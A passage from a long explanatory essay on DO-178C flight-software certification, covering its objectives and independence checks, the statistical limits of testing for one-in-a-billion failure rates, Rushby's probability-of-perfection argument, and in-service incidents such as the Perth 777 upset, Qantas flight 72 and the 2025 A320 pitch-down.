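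Rushby thinks this objective serves three purposes, although DO-178C doesn't state them. The obvious one is to test the executable code thoroughly, which matters because nobody fully trusts the compiler. The objective also forces developers to write detailed requirements. The tests must come from the requirements and exercise every branch of the code, so the requirements need roughly the same branches. If the requirement said only "keep the feed tanks supplied", a tester would have no basis for writing the test TFT. Finally, the objective exposes code that no test based on the requirements can reach. Experience has shown that such code, though it looks harmless, can sometimes run in situations the requirements did not anticipate.

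The purposes of MC/DC matter when a company proposes a substitute, because DO-178C allows alternative methods that fulfil the intent of an objective. A company might offer a mathematical analysis that examines the code more thoroughly than any set of tests. This would serve the obvious purpose of MC/DC better, but the company might no longer have to write such detailed requirements or find its unreachable code. The regulator could approve the change without realising that these benefits had been lost.

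### Checking the work and measuring the result

Engineers can gain confidence in a program by measuring the product, which means running the finished program in realistic conditions long enough to count its failures and estimate how often it will fail in future. They can also assure the process by gathering reasons to believe that people who worked this way would have found the serious errors. DO-178C involves extensive testing of the finished program, but it is mainly process assurance. The tests show whether the program meets its requirements, and coverage measures how thorough the tests are. None of the standard's objectives, at any level, concerns how often the program fails.

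Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. They kept as close to its wording as they could and added as little as possible, and several specialists reviewed the result, including the FAA's former chief scientist for software. The main argument is that the high-level requirements faithfully develop the system requirements and the executable code meets the high-level requirements, so the software does its job at an acceptable level of safety. Most of the objectives for plans, configuration management, quality assurance and test coverage belong to a separate argument for confidence in this conclusion.

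In their reconstruction, the main argument for level A, the strictest level, is the same as for level B. All the additional work at level A is meant to increase confidence that the same claims are true.

They also looked for reasons why each set of objectives should be enough for its level and, with a few exceptions, found none in DO-178C or its supporting document. They could often write only that meeting the objectives is sufficient, without saying why. The committee members who wrote the document presumably discussed their reasons but didn't record them. The objectives may still be good, but without those reasons it is hard to say which ones a developer could safely drop, or which would still work for a different kind of software.

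### Who checks and who approves

Some DO-178C objectives require independence, which means that someone other than the author must do the checking. The checker can work for the same company, and a suitable tool can sometimes take the checker's place. Quality assurance staff must be independent at every software level, and they must also have the authority to ensure that the problems they find are corrected.

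Holloway and Graydon list what independence adds at level B. A second person must check that the high-level and low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and compliant with the requirements above them, and that their algorithms are accurate. A second person must also check the source code, the executable code and the data files that configure the program, and confirm that the tests have covered the statements, the decisions and the connections between parts of the program. These checks make up thirteen objectives, which matches the increase from 8 to 21 in Rapita's count.

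The developer must meet the objectives and satisfy the regulator that it has done so. The FAA delegates much of the work of checking this to Designated Engineering Representatives (DERs). It approves them individually, but they work for the companies whose software they assess, or for outside firms. They follow a project through four reviews, which the industry calls stages of involvement.

The first review takes place when the plans are ready, and its aim is to agree that software developed according to them would be acceptable. The second typically comes when about half of the requirements, design and code exist, and the third when the developers are about halfway through verification. Reviewing unfinished work lets a DER catch a bad practice before the developers have repeated it throughout the program. The last review covers all the evidence, and the FAA then makes the final decision.

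Rushby acknowledges that having a company's own employee act as the FAA's designated engineering representative (DER) can look like a conflict of interest, but he gives two arguments for it. An employee may know the system much better than a visiting official could, and the FAA can put far more people on the job than it could employ itself. Unlike European authorities, the FAA does not charge companies for certification, so it has to find staff elsewhere. The first argument is weaker when a company sends the work to a distant contractor and hires an outside consultant as the DER. Rushby was already worried in 2011 that this was becoming common.

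DO-178C's independence rules separate the person who wrote the code from the person who checks it, but both may work for the same company, which wants the aircraft approved on time. That leaves a conflict of interest, so the system relies on the FAA's supervision and on Designated Engineering Representatives (DERs) who are willing to withhold approval from the people who pay them.

A company can reuse approved software in a new aircraft, but it cannot rely on the old approval alone. EASA expects it to examine how the software has performed in earlier installations. If there have been safety problems in service, airworthiness directives or open problem reports that could affect safety on the new aircraft, the company must plan to resolve them.

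### Proofs and tools

Tests cover only some of the situations a program could encounter. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds in every situation a model describes. Companies had used them on some flight software under DO-178B, but had trouble getting certification credit for them, partly because so much of the standard's text on verification used the word "test". A company that had proved a piece of code correct could still have to run the usual tests on it.

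DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, sets out when formal analysis can count towards DO-178C's objectives. The model of the software must be conservative, and the analysis method must be sound. Such an analysis may raise false alarms, but it will not miss an error of the kind it is designed to find.

Rushby reports that the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins applied a formal method called model checking to software requirements and found it valuable for checking that they had certain safety properties. A model checker is a program that works through the states a model can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. On the imaginary airliner, an engineer could use one to look for any sequence of fuel levels and switch settings that leaves a feed tank empty while there is fuel elsewhere. If the requirements allowed such a sequence, the engineer would learn of it before anybody wrote the code.

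Tools like these can have faults too, so developers sometimes have to qualify them by producing evidence that they work. The guidance for this is DO-330, which has its own objectives. The amount of evidence depends on the level of the flight software and the harm a faulty tool could do. A faulty compiler can put an error into the program, while a faulty checking tool can only fail to find one. Most companies don't think it's worthwhile to qualify a compiler, so they test its output instead. DO-178C is stricter than its predecessor about checking tools whose results let developers skip another check.

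### What DO-178C leaves out

The difference between verification and validation, terms people often use interchangeably, sets the limits of DO-178C. Verification is checking that each product of development meets the requirements set for it. Validation is checking that the requirements themselves are right and complete. In the fuel program, testing that the pump starts when the tank's fuel level falls below its minimum is verification, while asking whether the pump should start then is validation.

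The engineers who design and assess the whole system under ARP4754B and ARP4761A are mainly responsible for validation. Their work ends at the system requirements, and Rushby explains that the work after that is about implementing those requirements correctly. He writes in a set of slides that "DO-178B is about correctness, not safety", and DO-178C has the same boundary. The main exception is derived requirements, which go back to the safety engineers because nobody has yet considered them at the level of the aircraft.

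Suppose one of the feed tanks on the imaginary airliner springs a leak. Its level falls below the minimum and automatic transfer is on, so the program starts the pump. The tank keeps leaking and the program keeps pumping until the fuel from the outer tanks has gone overboard. The requirements and the code trace fully to each other, the tests pass with complete MC/DC, and an independent reviewer has confirmed it all. The program meets its requirements, but nobody considered leaks when writing them.

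An alert programmer or tester might have spotted the danger and told the system's designers, and DO-178C provides for such feedback. But none of its 71 objectives is to establish that the system requirements are right. Holloway and Graydon had to assume this in their reconstruction, which relies on a separate and effective safety assessment. If that assessment has missed something, developers can meet every objective and still deliver dangerous software.

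Rushby considers the handover from system requirements to software requirements a particular weakness, even though DO-178C has objectives meant to keep them consistent. He says in his 2015 report that investigators have traced some incidents to faulty requirements for systems that run on software, and that DO-178C does not cover such faults. A claim that no serious incident has come from faulty software may therefore be true only because the speaker counts these as system faults.

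Software certification also largely leaves out the pilots. An autopilot can do exactly what its designers intended and still confuse the crew about which mode it is in. Rushby argues that such confusion often results from poor design rather than human weakness, but says that software certification did not cover it when he wrote in 2011. Examining one program also can't reveal every dangerous interaction, since a fuel program may behave well until a failure elsewhere sends it misleading data. The FAA therefore doesn't approve software in isolation, although Rushby doubts that reviewers can still follow all the interactions in a modern airliner.

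## What testing can and cannot show

DO-178C sets no failure rate for software to meet, because nobody can test a program long enough to confirm a rate as low as one failure in a billion flight hours.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The regulations require a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". Under FAA guidance, this means the condition is not expected to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. The guidance allows engineers to use a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion, as an aid to judgement. The figure is 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions and 10⁻⁵ for major ones.

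Rushby derives the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour in two ways. Suppose there are 100 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly 9.9 million hours, or about 10⁷. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, for a total of 100 conditions. Dividing an allowance of one catastrophe in 10⁷ hours equally among them gives each condition 10⁻⁹ per hour. At this rate, any single condition has about a 1 per cent chance of ever occurring in the fleet, though all 100 together would cause one catastrophe on average.

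The other derivation starts from the safety record of older aircraft, which had little software. They had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. That is a rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which again gives 10⁻⁹ when divided among 100 conditions.

These are round numbers, and some are out of date. Manufacturers now build thousands of some aircraft types, which fly more hours a year and stay in service longer. But a much weaker target, such as 10⁻⁵ per hour, would plainly be too weak, because a single failure condition would then cause about 100 catastrophes even in Rushby's small fleet.

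### Three billion hours

Software can have a failure rate even though a program doesn't wear out and a bug produces the same error whenever the same circumstances recur, because those circumstances vary from flight to flight. The fuel program with the missing brackets, for example, fails only when a crew selects manual transfer while the feed tank is full enough, so its failure rate depends on how often that happens.

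Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, turned this into a simple model in 1993 (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. After T hours without a failure, a tester can therefore put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/T on the failure rate, because a program with a higher rate would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of failing by then.

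Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. One computer would need about 340,000 years, and 10,000 computers running day and night would need 34 years. If the program fails and somebody corrects it, the count starts again because the corrected program is a different one. A new airliner may make about 1,000 test flights before certification. If each lasted an hour, the bound would be 0.003 per hour, three million times the target.

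Faster testing helps only with some kinds of program. Butler and Finelli calculated that about sixteen months of testing could show that a program meets a similar target if it receives one input a day and testers can run it in a tenth of a second. But a flight control program receives ten or more inputs every second, and testers can't run it much faster than it runs in the air. Testers also need a way to tell whether each answer is right.

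Computers have since become much cheaper and faster, so engineers can simulate far more flying. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this has eased the statistical problem. They argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator accurately reproduces real flight and whether the "test oracle", the method for judging which answers are right, ever approves a wrong one.

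### Testing, fixing and testing again

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to estimate how long a program would take to reach the target if testers fixed each bug they found. After testers had removed one bug, the program still failed on 98 per cent of its inputs. After they had removed six, it failed on fewer than one in a thousand. If this trend continued, the program would meet a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

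The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each correction brings a smaller improvement than the last, and the next fault takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that total testing time for a military-style command and control system grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

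A correction can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini report evidence that some large systems stop improving after a long history of corrections, because the next correction is as likely to make the software worse as better. LeCun's "continuous & iterative refinement" describes the early part of this process well. A program that fails on most of its inputs can improve greatly in a few rounds, and that is enough for many products, but improvement becomes very slow long before the failure rate reaches 10⁻⁹.

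Some engineers hoped to avoid the problem by having three teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, and the failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem hard. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting may still make a system safer, but to know how much safer, engineers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing a single very reliable program.

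### Even odds

The 95 per cent in these calculations is how often a program with a failure rate worse than the target would fail the test, not the probability that the program meets its target. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts this with the Bayesian approach, in which an assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called the prior, and revises it as results come in. This directly gives the probability that the software will keep working, which is what passengers care about.

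In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini assumed that the failure rate was constant, that the tests resembled real use, and that the assessor started out close to ignorant, with a flat prior that favoured no failure rate over any other. They found that after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for a given time without a failure has only an even chance of running that long again without one. If it has run for 1,000 hours, its chance of running for another million without a failure is about one in a thousand.

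An assessor who already has good reason to trust the program will be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from what they believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand for 1,000 hours of testing without a failure to give the program an even chance of lasting a million more. In one of their examples, the assessor had to start with a 46 per cent chance that it would last that long, so the test raised the probability by only four percentage points.

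Littlewood and Strigini then looked for evidence that could justify so strong a prior. A good record for the development method isn't enough. If all ten earlier projects had succeeded, the simplest Bayesian rule would give the next one an 11/12 chance of success, and nobody could be sure that the earlier programs really were ultra-reliable. A mathematical proof may contain mistakes or fail to match the real world. They thought that combining all this evidence would help but still fall far short. They concluded that even if engineers reached such a rate, nobody would know until the product had seen very extensive use.

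The aviation industry did not dispute this. DO-178A, the 1985 edition of the software guidance, reports that an attempt to set numerical limits on the probability of software errors was abandoned because no available method gave trustworthy results. In Littlewood and Strigini's paraphrase of the industry's position, the industry required a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". They admitted in 2011 that some people had called this a caricature.

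Other people drew opposite conclusions from Littlewood and Strigini's argument. By 2011, some practitioners wanted to stop using probabilities for software, which they considered a waste of effort and a temptation to self-deception. Others said that if nobody could demonstrate 10⁻⁹, DO-178B was right not to require it. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both views. They said the two camps disagreed about which practices give better grounds for expecting few accidents, and that this is itself a question about probability.

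### Possible perfection

Development assurance is hard to reconcile with the numerical target. The tolerable failure rate falls by a factor of 100 from level B to level A, but DO-178C adds only two objectives and more independent checking. The objectives also concern the software's correctness, and it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate.

Rushby answers with the idea of perfect software, which he credits to Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. Perfect software will never cause a safety failure, however long it operates. It does what its requirements should have specified, whereas correct software does what they actually specify. The fuel program that pumped fuel into a leaking tank was correct but not perfect. A claim of perfection also depends on where the software is used, because *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based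 systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, defines perfection for a specific operating environment.

Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can assign a probability that it is, and more checking can raise that probability. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same task and checked equally thoroughly. The probability of perfection is the share of those programs that would never cause a safety failure.

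A perfect program cannot fail, so only an imperfect one contributes to the risk. This gives Rushby's bound:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect)

The last term is the probability that the program fails if it is imperfect. Assurance reduces the probability of imperfection, and testing gives an upper bound on how often an imperfect program would fail.

Different industries rely on different factors in this product. Rushby says that nuclear regulators assume the software in a reactor's protection system is imperfect, so they require enough random testing to show that it would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If they accepted that ordinary assurance gave at least a 90 per cent chance of perfection, tests showing less than one failure in 100 demands would support the same claim. By contrast, aircraft certification in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, so the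 whole claim rests on assurance.

On that reading, the probability that a level A program is imperfect would have to be below 10⁻⁹, and Rushby doubts that it is. Several incidents had involved flight software with far less than a billion hours in service, so he estimates that the actual failure rate may be 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Aircraft also undergo extensive testing as complete systems, for which developers claim no credit under DO-178B. He thinks this testing could plausibly show that imperfect software would fail less than once in 1,000 times. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives 10⁻⁴, so assurance would need to show only that no more than one program in 10,000 is imperfect.

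That would still be a remarkable achievement, but the division depends heavily on a guess about how much testing supports. If it supports 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻³, the same failure rate implies that one program in 100 is imperfect. We can't tell from the failure rate alone how much of the safety came from each source. Rushby's slides give both accounts, one with a probability of imperfection below 10⁻⁹ and the other with about 10⁻⁴, and he writes that he does not know which is true.

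He also says that he is "cutting a lot of corners". The sketch mixes failures per hour with failures per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the software has to act. It also mixes chance in the world, such as the weather during a flight, with the assessor's ignorance about the program. Finally, it multiplies the probability that the program is imperfect by how often it would fail if it were, as if the assessor's beliefs about the two were independent. An assessor who finds the requirements muddled will probably raise both estimates, so multiplying their averages would understate the risk.

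### Starting from cautious beliefs

Later researchers have used a method called conservative Bayesian inference to try to combine assurance and failure-free operation without inventing a complete prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, such as a 90 per cent chance that the software has no dangerous faults. The researchers then find which prior consistent with these beliefs gives the most pessimistic prediction.

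In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) consider a safety system fitted to one model of car. Suppose an assessor gives it a 50 per cent chance of having no dangerous faults, and the whole fleet then drives for a year without a failure. The most pessimistic assumption is that a faulty system would have had about a 41 per cent chance of getting through that year. The year's record then raises the probability of no faults from 50 to about 71 per cent. The probability of a second year without failure is 71 per cent plus 41 per cent of the remaining 29, or about 83 per cent. An assessor with Littlewood and Strigini's flat prior would have given a second year without failure only a 50 per cent chance.

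The worst case is in the middle because an extremely faulty system would already have failed, and an almost perfect one is unlikely to fail next year. According to Rushby, aircraft certification assumes that imperfect software is certain to fail. This assumption is less cautious than it sounds, because if it were true, a single safe flight would prove the software perfect.

As the prediction looks further ahead, the guaranteed probability falls back towards the one the assessor started with, but never below it. If the software has a 90 per cent chance of being free of dangerous faults, it has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing dangerously, however many hours it flies. This is much easier than a few thousand hours of testing to connect with "not anticipated in the life of all aircraft of the type". Strigini and Povyakalo add that the public would also want to know how bad things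 could get in the other 10 per cent of cases, and only operating experience can put a bound on that.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) applies this to airliners. A successful aircraft type may make 10⁸ or 10⁹ flights, so 1,000 test flights reveal little about its whole life. Regulators can instead build confidence in stages, which the paper calls "bootstrapping". At first they need only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and if those months go well they have more evidence for the next six.

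Suppose ten aircraft each make four flights a day, or about 7,200 in the first six months. If the assessor starts with a 90 per cent probability of no dangerous faults and has 1,000 successful test flights, the method guarantees about a 93 per cent chance of no dangerous software failure in those months. If none occurs and 30 aircraft fly for the next six months, the figure rises to about 95 per cent, despite three times as many flights. These are worst cases, but a 5 or 7 per cent risk would be intolerable on an airliner, so the assessor would need to start much closer to certainty that the software has no dangerous faults.

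The source of that starting probability is unclear. The 2014 paper proposes asking certifiers to estimate how many of 100 systems that met a group of objectives would ever fail because of a fault those objectives address. It also suggests counting systems that have never failed in service, and acknowledges that both approaches have weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects the obvious evidence, such as how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false.

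The mathematics can also mislead if its assumptions are wrong. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to more detailed beliefs and to software that has already failed. They warn that a prior that is cautious for one prediction may not be cautious for another. They also note that the usual model treats each demand as independent, and that small departures from independence can make a large difference. If a fleet flies the same routes in the same weather, its thousandth flight adds less evidence than its first. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a growing run of successes can eventually reduce an assessor's worst-case confidence, though not if the software might be free of faults.

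Operating records can also be ambiguous. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends that an assessor who doesn't know which kinds of failure occurred use the lowest confidence that any of the possibilities would give.

### What each side can claim

Waiting for accidents cannot establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ before deployment, because there is no service record yet, and it is not much better afterwards. A failure condition that just met the target would probably never occur in Rushby's fleet, so investigators would have no accident to learn from. One that occurred often enough to teach them a lot would be far above the target. Engineers can still learn from lesser failures, and in the bootstrapping argument uneventful service is an important part of building confidence. But that argument requires a strong reason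 to trust the software before it first carries passengers, and it no longer holds if the software has a serious failure.

People who credit prior assurance for the safety record can reasonably say that the checking reduces the number of dangerous faults, but they can't cite DO-178C as a measurement of the failure rate. Rushby's two estimates of the probability of imperfection differ by a factor of 100,000, and both are compatible with a record without crashes. The sociologist John Downer argues from the same limits on testing that the record needs a different explanation.

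The limits on testing don't imply that the software is dangerous. Butler and Finelli expected major disasters involving computers in life-critical systems to become more frequent unless design and verification methods changed substantially. Eighteen years later, airlines relied on far more software, but Rushby knew of no such disaster in passenger service.

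## The service record of certified software

In 2011 Rushby wrote that "no crash in passenger service has been ascribed to software error". He was describing modern aircraft flown by airlines and in airspace that meet North American and Western European standards. Dewi Daniels, a British specialist in flight software, made nearly the same claim in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service. Daniels called it "comforting and surprising" that nobody had ascribed a hull loss in passenger service to software failure.

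He repeated the claim in 2018 on a mailing list for safety engineers, when there were over 25,000 jet airliners. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University who compiled a public list of computer-related aircraft incidents, replied that it was true "as far as public information goes", but that there could well have been such an accident. He named three flights on which he thought it might have happened. Daniels (2018), in *A small taste of what we're up against*, agreed that software had contributed to a number of incidents. He had listed 15 in a 2011 paper and suspected that others had never become public.

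Even the people who make the claim think flight software sometimes goes wrong. They worded the claim carefully, and each qualifier excludes some cases.

### What the qualifiers exclude

A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it too badly to be worth repairing. Injuries don't affect the classification, so if an airliner throws a hundred passengers against the ceiling but lands intact, the event isn't a hull loss, though it may well be an accident under ICAO's definition.

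"Passenger service" excludes test flights, military flights and cargo flights. The 2025 crash of a UPS cargo aircraft on take-off from Louisville, for example, falls outside the claim whatever its cause. The exclusion has mattered at least twice. In one case, Ladkin pointed out, Airbus lost an A330 on a test flight in June 1994, partly because the design at that time took critical flight information away from the pilots when the nose was very high.

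The other case is the crash of an Airbus A400M military transport near Seville in May 2015, during a test flight before delivery. Three of the four engines stopped responding properly soon after take-off, and four of the six people aboard died. Press reports at the time said somebody installing software on the engines' control computers had accidentally erased calibration data the software needed.

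This crash can reasonably be left out of estimates of the risk to airline passengers, because the operator was not an airline and such flights are meant to catch faults before delivery. But it is relevant to whether a mistake with flight software can bring down a modern aircraft. The crew were checking a newly built example of a type already in service, and the engines would have failed in the same way if it had been carrying troops. Whether the cause was a software error is less clear, since the program may have been sound and only its data missing. Software standards do cover such data, as DO-178C has objectives for checking the files that configure a program.

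The word "ascribed" makes the claim depend on what investigators write, and they seldom name a single cause. In January 2025, for example, an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to CNN's *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, too much reliance on pilots to see each other, an overstretched control tower and the army's training on altimeters. It also found that limitations of the collision alerting systems on both aircraft contributed. Those systems run on software, but a limitation isn't an error, because a system can work as designed and still give too little warning.

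The claim also concerns only software aboard the aircraft. Rushby mentions that investigators partly attributed the 1997 crash of Korean Air flight 801 in Guam to a wrongly configured database on the ground. On 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at New York's LaGuardia airport hit a fire engine that was crossing the runway, and both pilots died. According to To Vima's *Σύγκρουση αεροσκάφους με πυροσβεστικό όχημα στο αεροδρόμιο LaGuardia* (2026), which summarises the preliminary report, the airport's surveillance system for detecting such conflicts gave the controllers no warning. Even if investigators eventually blame that system's software, the claim about flight software will stand, because authorities have traditionally certified air traffic control software to different criteria, as Rushby notes.

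The service record of certified software depends heavily on what counts as a software fault. Suppose a program does what its requirements specify but causes an accident because the requirements didn't foresee the situation. Ladkin observed that some people would call this a software fault, because the software behaved in an unwanted way, while others would say the software was fine. Under the first definition, the record has to include the Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, all in passenger service.

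Daniels and Rushby made their claims before the MAX crashes, so those claims do not cover the years since. The accidents at Washington and LaGuardia do not contradict them, but two accidents cannot represent all the others. A defensible version for 2026 would be that, at least in the cases engineers usually discuss, investigators have not traced an airliner crash in passenger service to a program that departed from its requirements. That record is still remarkable, but the claim is much narrower than "software has never caused a crash".

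### A Boeing 777 near Perth, 2005

The three flights that follow all landed safely, and in each case investigators or the manufacturer found something wrong with certified flight software.

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth, Western Australia, when its displays indicated that it was close to flying both too slowly and too fast. The nose rose by itself. The aircraft climbed from 38,000 feet to about 41,000, its speed fell from 270 knots to 158, and the stall warning went off. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pushed the nose down. The automatic throttle, responding to the same false readings, then began to add thrust, and he had to hold it back by hand. After a second climb of 2,000 feet, the crew got the aircraft under control and checked their speed and height with air traffic control. They flew back to Perth manually, and nobody was hurt.

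The trouble came from the air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), which supplies the flight computers with data on the aircraft's motion. The unit had six accelerometers, more than it needed, so that it could keep working if one failed. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), one had failed in June 2001. Most failed accelerometers read zero, but this one produced high values. The unit stopped using it, and the airline was allowed to keep flying without repairing or replacing the unit. Boeing told the ATSB that operators decided when to replace such a unit on economic grounds, not safety grounds.

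The maintenance computer kept a record of the failure, but the unit's software didn't check this record when it started up. The omission did no harm for four years. Then a second accelerometer failed, and the software correctly excluded it but started using the first one again. The flight computers began receiving false acceleration readings.

The flaw had been in every version of the software since certification, but in one early version other functions happened to suppress its effect. In December 1998 the manufacturer released a new version that changed those functions to make the unit easier to repair in the workshop, and no one noticed that the changes exposed the flaw again. The manufacturer had developed the software under DO-178A, with some of the improvements planned for DO-178B. The certification tests checked all the features of the navigation software, but none reproduced an accelerometer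 failing to a high value, then a restart, then the failure of a second accelerometer.

The primary flight computer kept the upset from being worse by comparing the unit's accelerations with those from a separate backup unit and limiting any extreme values. Boeing had included this comparison in case the unit ever produced wild outputs, and kept it even after analysis and tests indicated that this couldn't happen.

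The pilots recovered by disconnecting the autopilot and flying manually. They had no checklist for unreliable airspeed because the designers had thought the situation impossible on this aircraft. The event is one reason Daniels worries that aviation has relied on its automation less than people suppose. If pilots become less able to take over, the same software could have a worse record.

On 29 August the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to go back to the early version, in which the flaw had no effect. A corrected version followed in November. This time the manufacturer included tests in which several internal parts failed and the power was then switched off and on. It also used additional tools to check the software for other weaknesses of the same type and found none. Boeing added the missing checklist in December 2006.

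### Qantas flight 72, 2008

Three years later, on 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three ADIRUs began sending intermittent false values. The faulty unit came from a different manufacturer than the one on the Boeing. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the false values included spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A very high angle means the wing is about to stall. Two minutes after the false values began, the flight control computers responded by pushing the nose down.

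The aircraft pitched down twice, and people who were not strapped in hit the ceiling. The ATSB counted injuries to at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew, and 51 people received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened. The crew regained level flight and landed, and nobody died. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* classes the event as an accident and the damage as minor and repaired, so the accident is not a hull loss.

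The unit had sent bad data, and the flight control computers' algorithm for filtering out bad angle-of-attack data couldn't cope with spikes in this pattern. Airbus redesigned the algorithm. The investigators never found out what had started the spikes. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) quotes their conclusion that it was probably a "rare type of internal or external trigger event". People had suspected radio transmissions from a nearby naval station, especially after a unit on another Qantas aircraft malfunctioned in the same area that December, and the investigators considered that explanation too.

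Daniels adds, citing the investigators' report, that the developers had worked to DO-178A and had written the requirements for the flight control computers in a formal specification language. Such a language makes requirements precise and helps engineers check that the program meets them. But engineers can only require the software to withstand a pattern of spikes if they have already thought of it.

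According to the report, the flaw had caused a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. That rate is far higher than the one in a billion hours allowed for a catastrophic failure condition, but within the one in ten million allowed for a hazardous one. Whether it was acceptable therefore depends on which category applies to an event that injured 119 people and killed nobody. A single event is also weak evidence for any particular rate.

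### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

The most recent of the three cases led to the largest correction. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when it pitched down without a command from the pilots and lost about 100 feet. Of the 124 people aboard, four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. These figures come from the US investigators' preliminary account, reproduced on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025).

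The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to the French investigation agency BEA's notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. Airbus and the regulators said that, in the worst case, the same fault could have moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

JetBlue's engineers traced the pitch-down to one of the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the elevators and ailerons. They replaced it, and the new one passed its test. Four weeks later, Airbus warned operators that the problem affected every aircraft with the same combination of hardware and software. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) attributes the problem to a vulnerability to solar flares in ELAC B computers running software version L104. High-energy particles can change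 a value in a computer's memory, and Airbus said publicly that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

EASA issued an emergency directive the same day, 28 November, and the FAA followed at once. Airlines had to fix each affected aircraft before it next carried passengers. Around 6,000 aircraft were affected, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). On newer aircraft the repair essentially reversed a recent software update and took a few hours at most, while some older ones needed different hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft of these types registered in the United States might need the change, which would take three hours of labour and cost $255 per aircraft. By 2 December, airlines across Asia had finished or nearly finished,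 according to TTR Weekly's *Asian airlines complete A320 software upgrades* (2025).

The official explanation remains tentative, despite the fast response. Airbus said in its alert that its investigation had identified the vulnerability. The American investigators were more cautious in their preliminary account, mentioning "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor" and saying that their inquiry was continuing. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive on 8 July 2026, still calls a malfunction of the computer only a possible contributing factor and does not mention the sun. It keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft but lets airlines install approved versions other than the one they had gone back to.

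Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computers. Their lawyers point out that French experts had not listed solar radiation as a likely cause (AirlineGeeks, *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*). According to the French notice, the pitch-down probably happened during a switchover from one ELAC to another. The notice is short and based on what the Americans first told the French. It doesn't contradict Airbus, because corrupted data in one computer might cause a switchover, but no investigator has yet confirmed that radiation caused this event.

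If Airbus is right, L104 could not tolerate corrupted data that the previous version could. The update had been through certification, but it left thousands of aircraft with a weakness that their regulators considered potentially catastrophic.

### Correction without crashes

These cases are evidence that assurance does not find every serious fault before an aircraft carries passengers. In each case, years of reviews and tests had missed a fault that appeared with passengers aboard. Engineers then changed the software of a whole fleet. They were learning from failures in service and, in the case of Qantas flight 72, from an accident, though not a crash.

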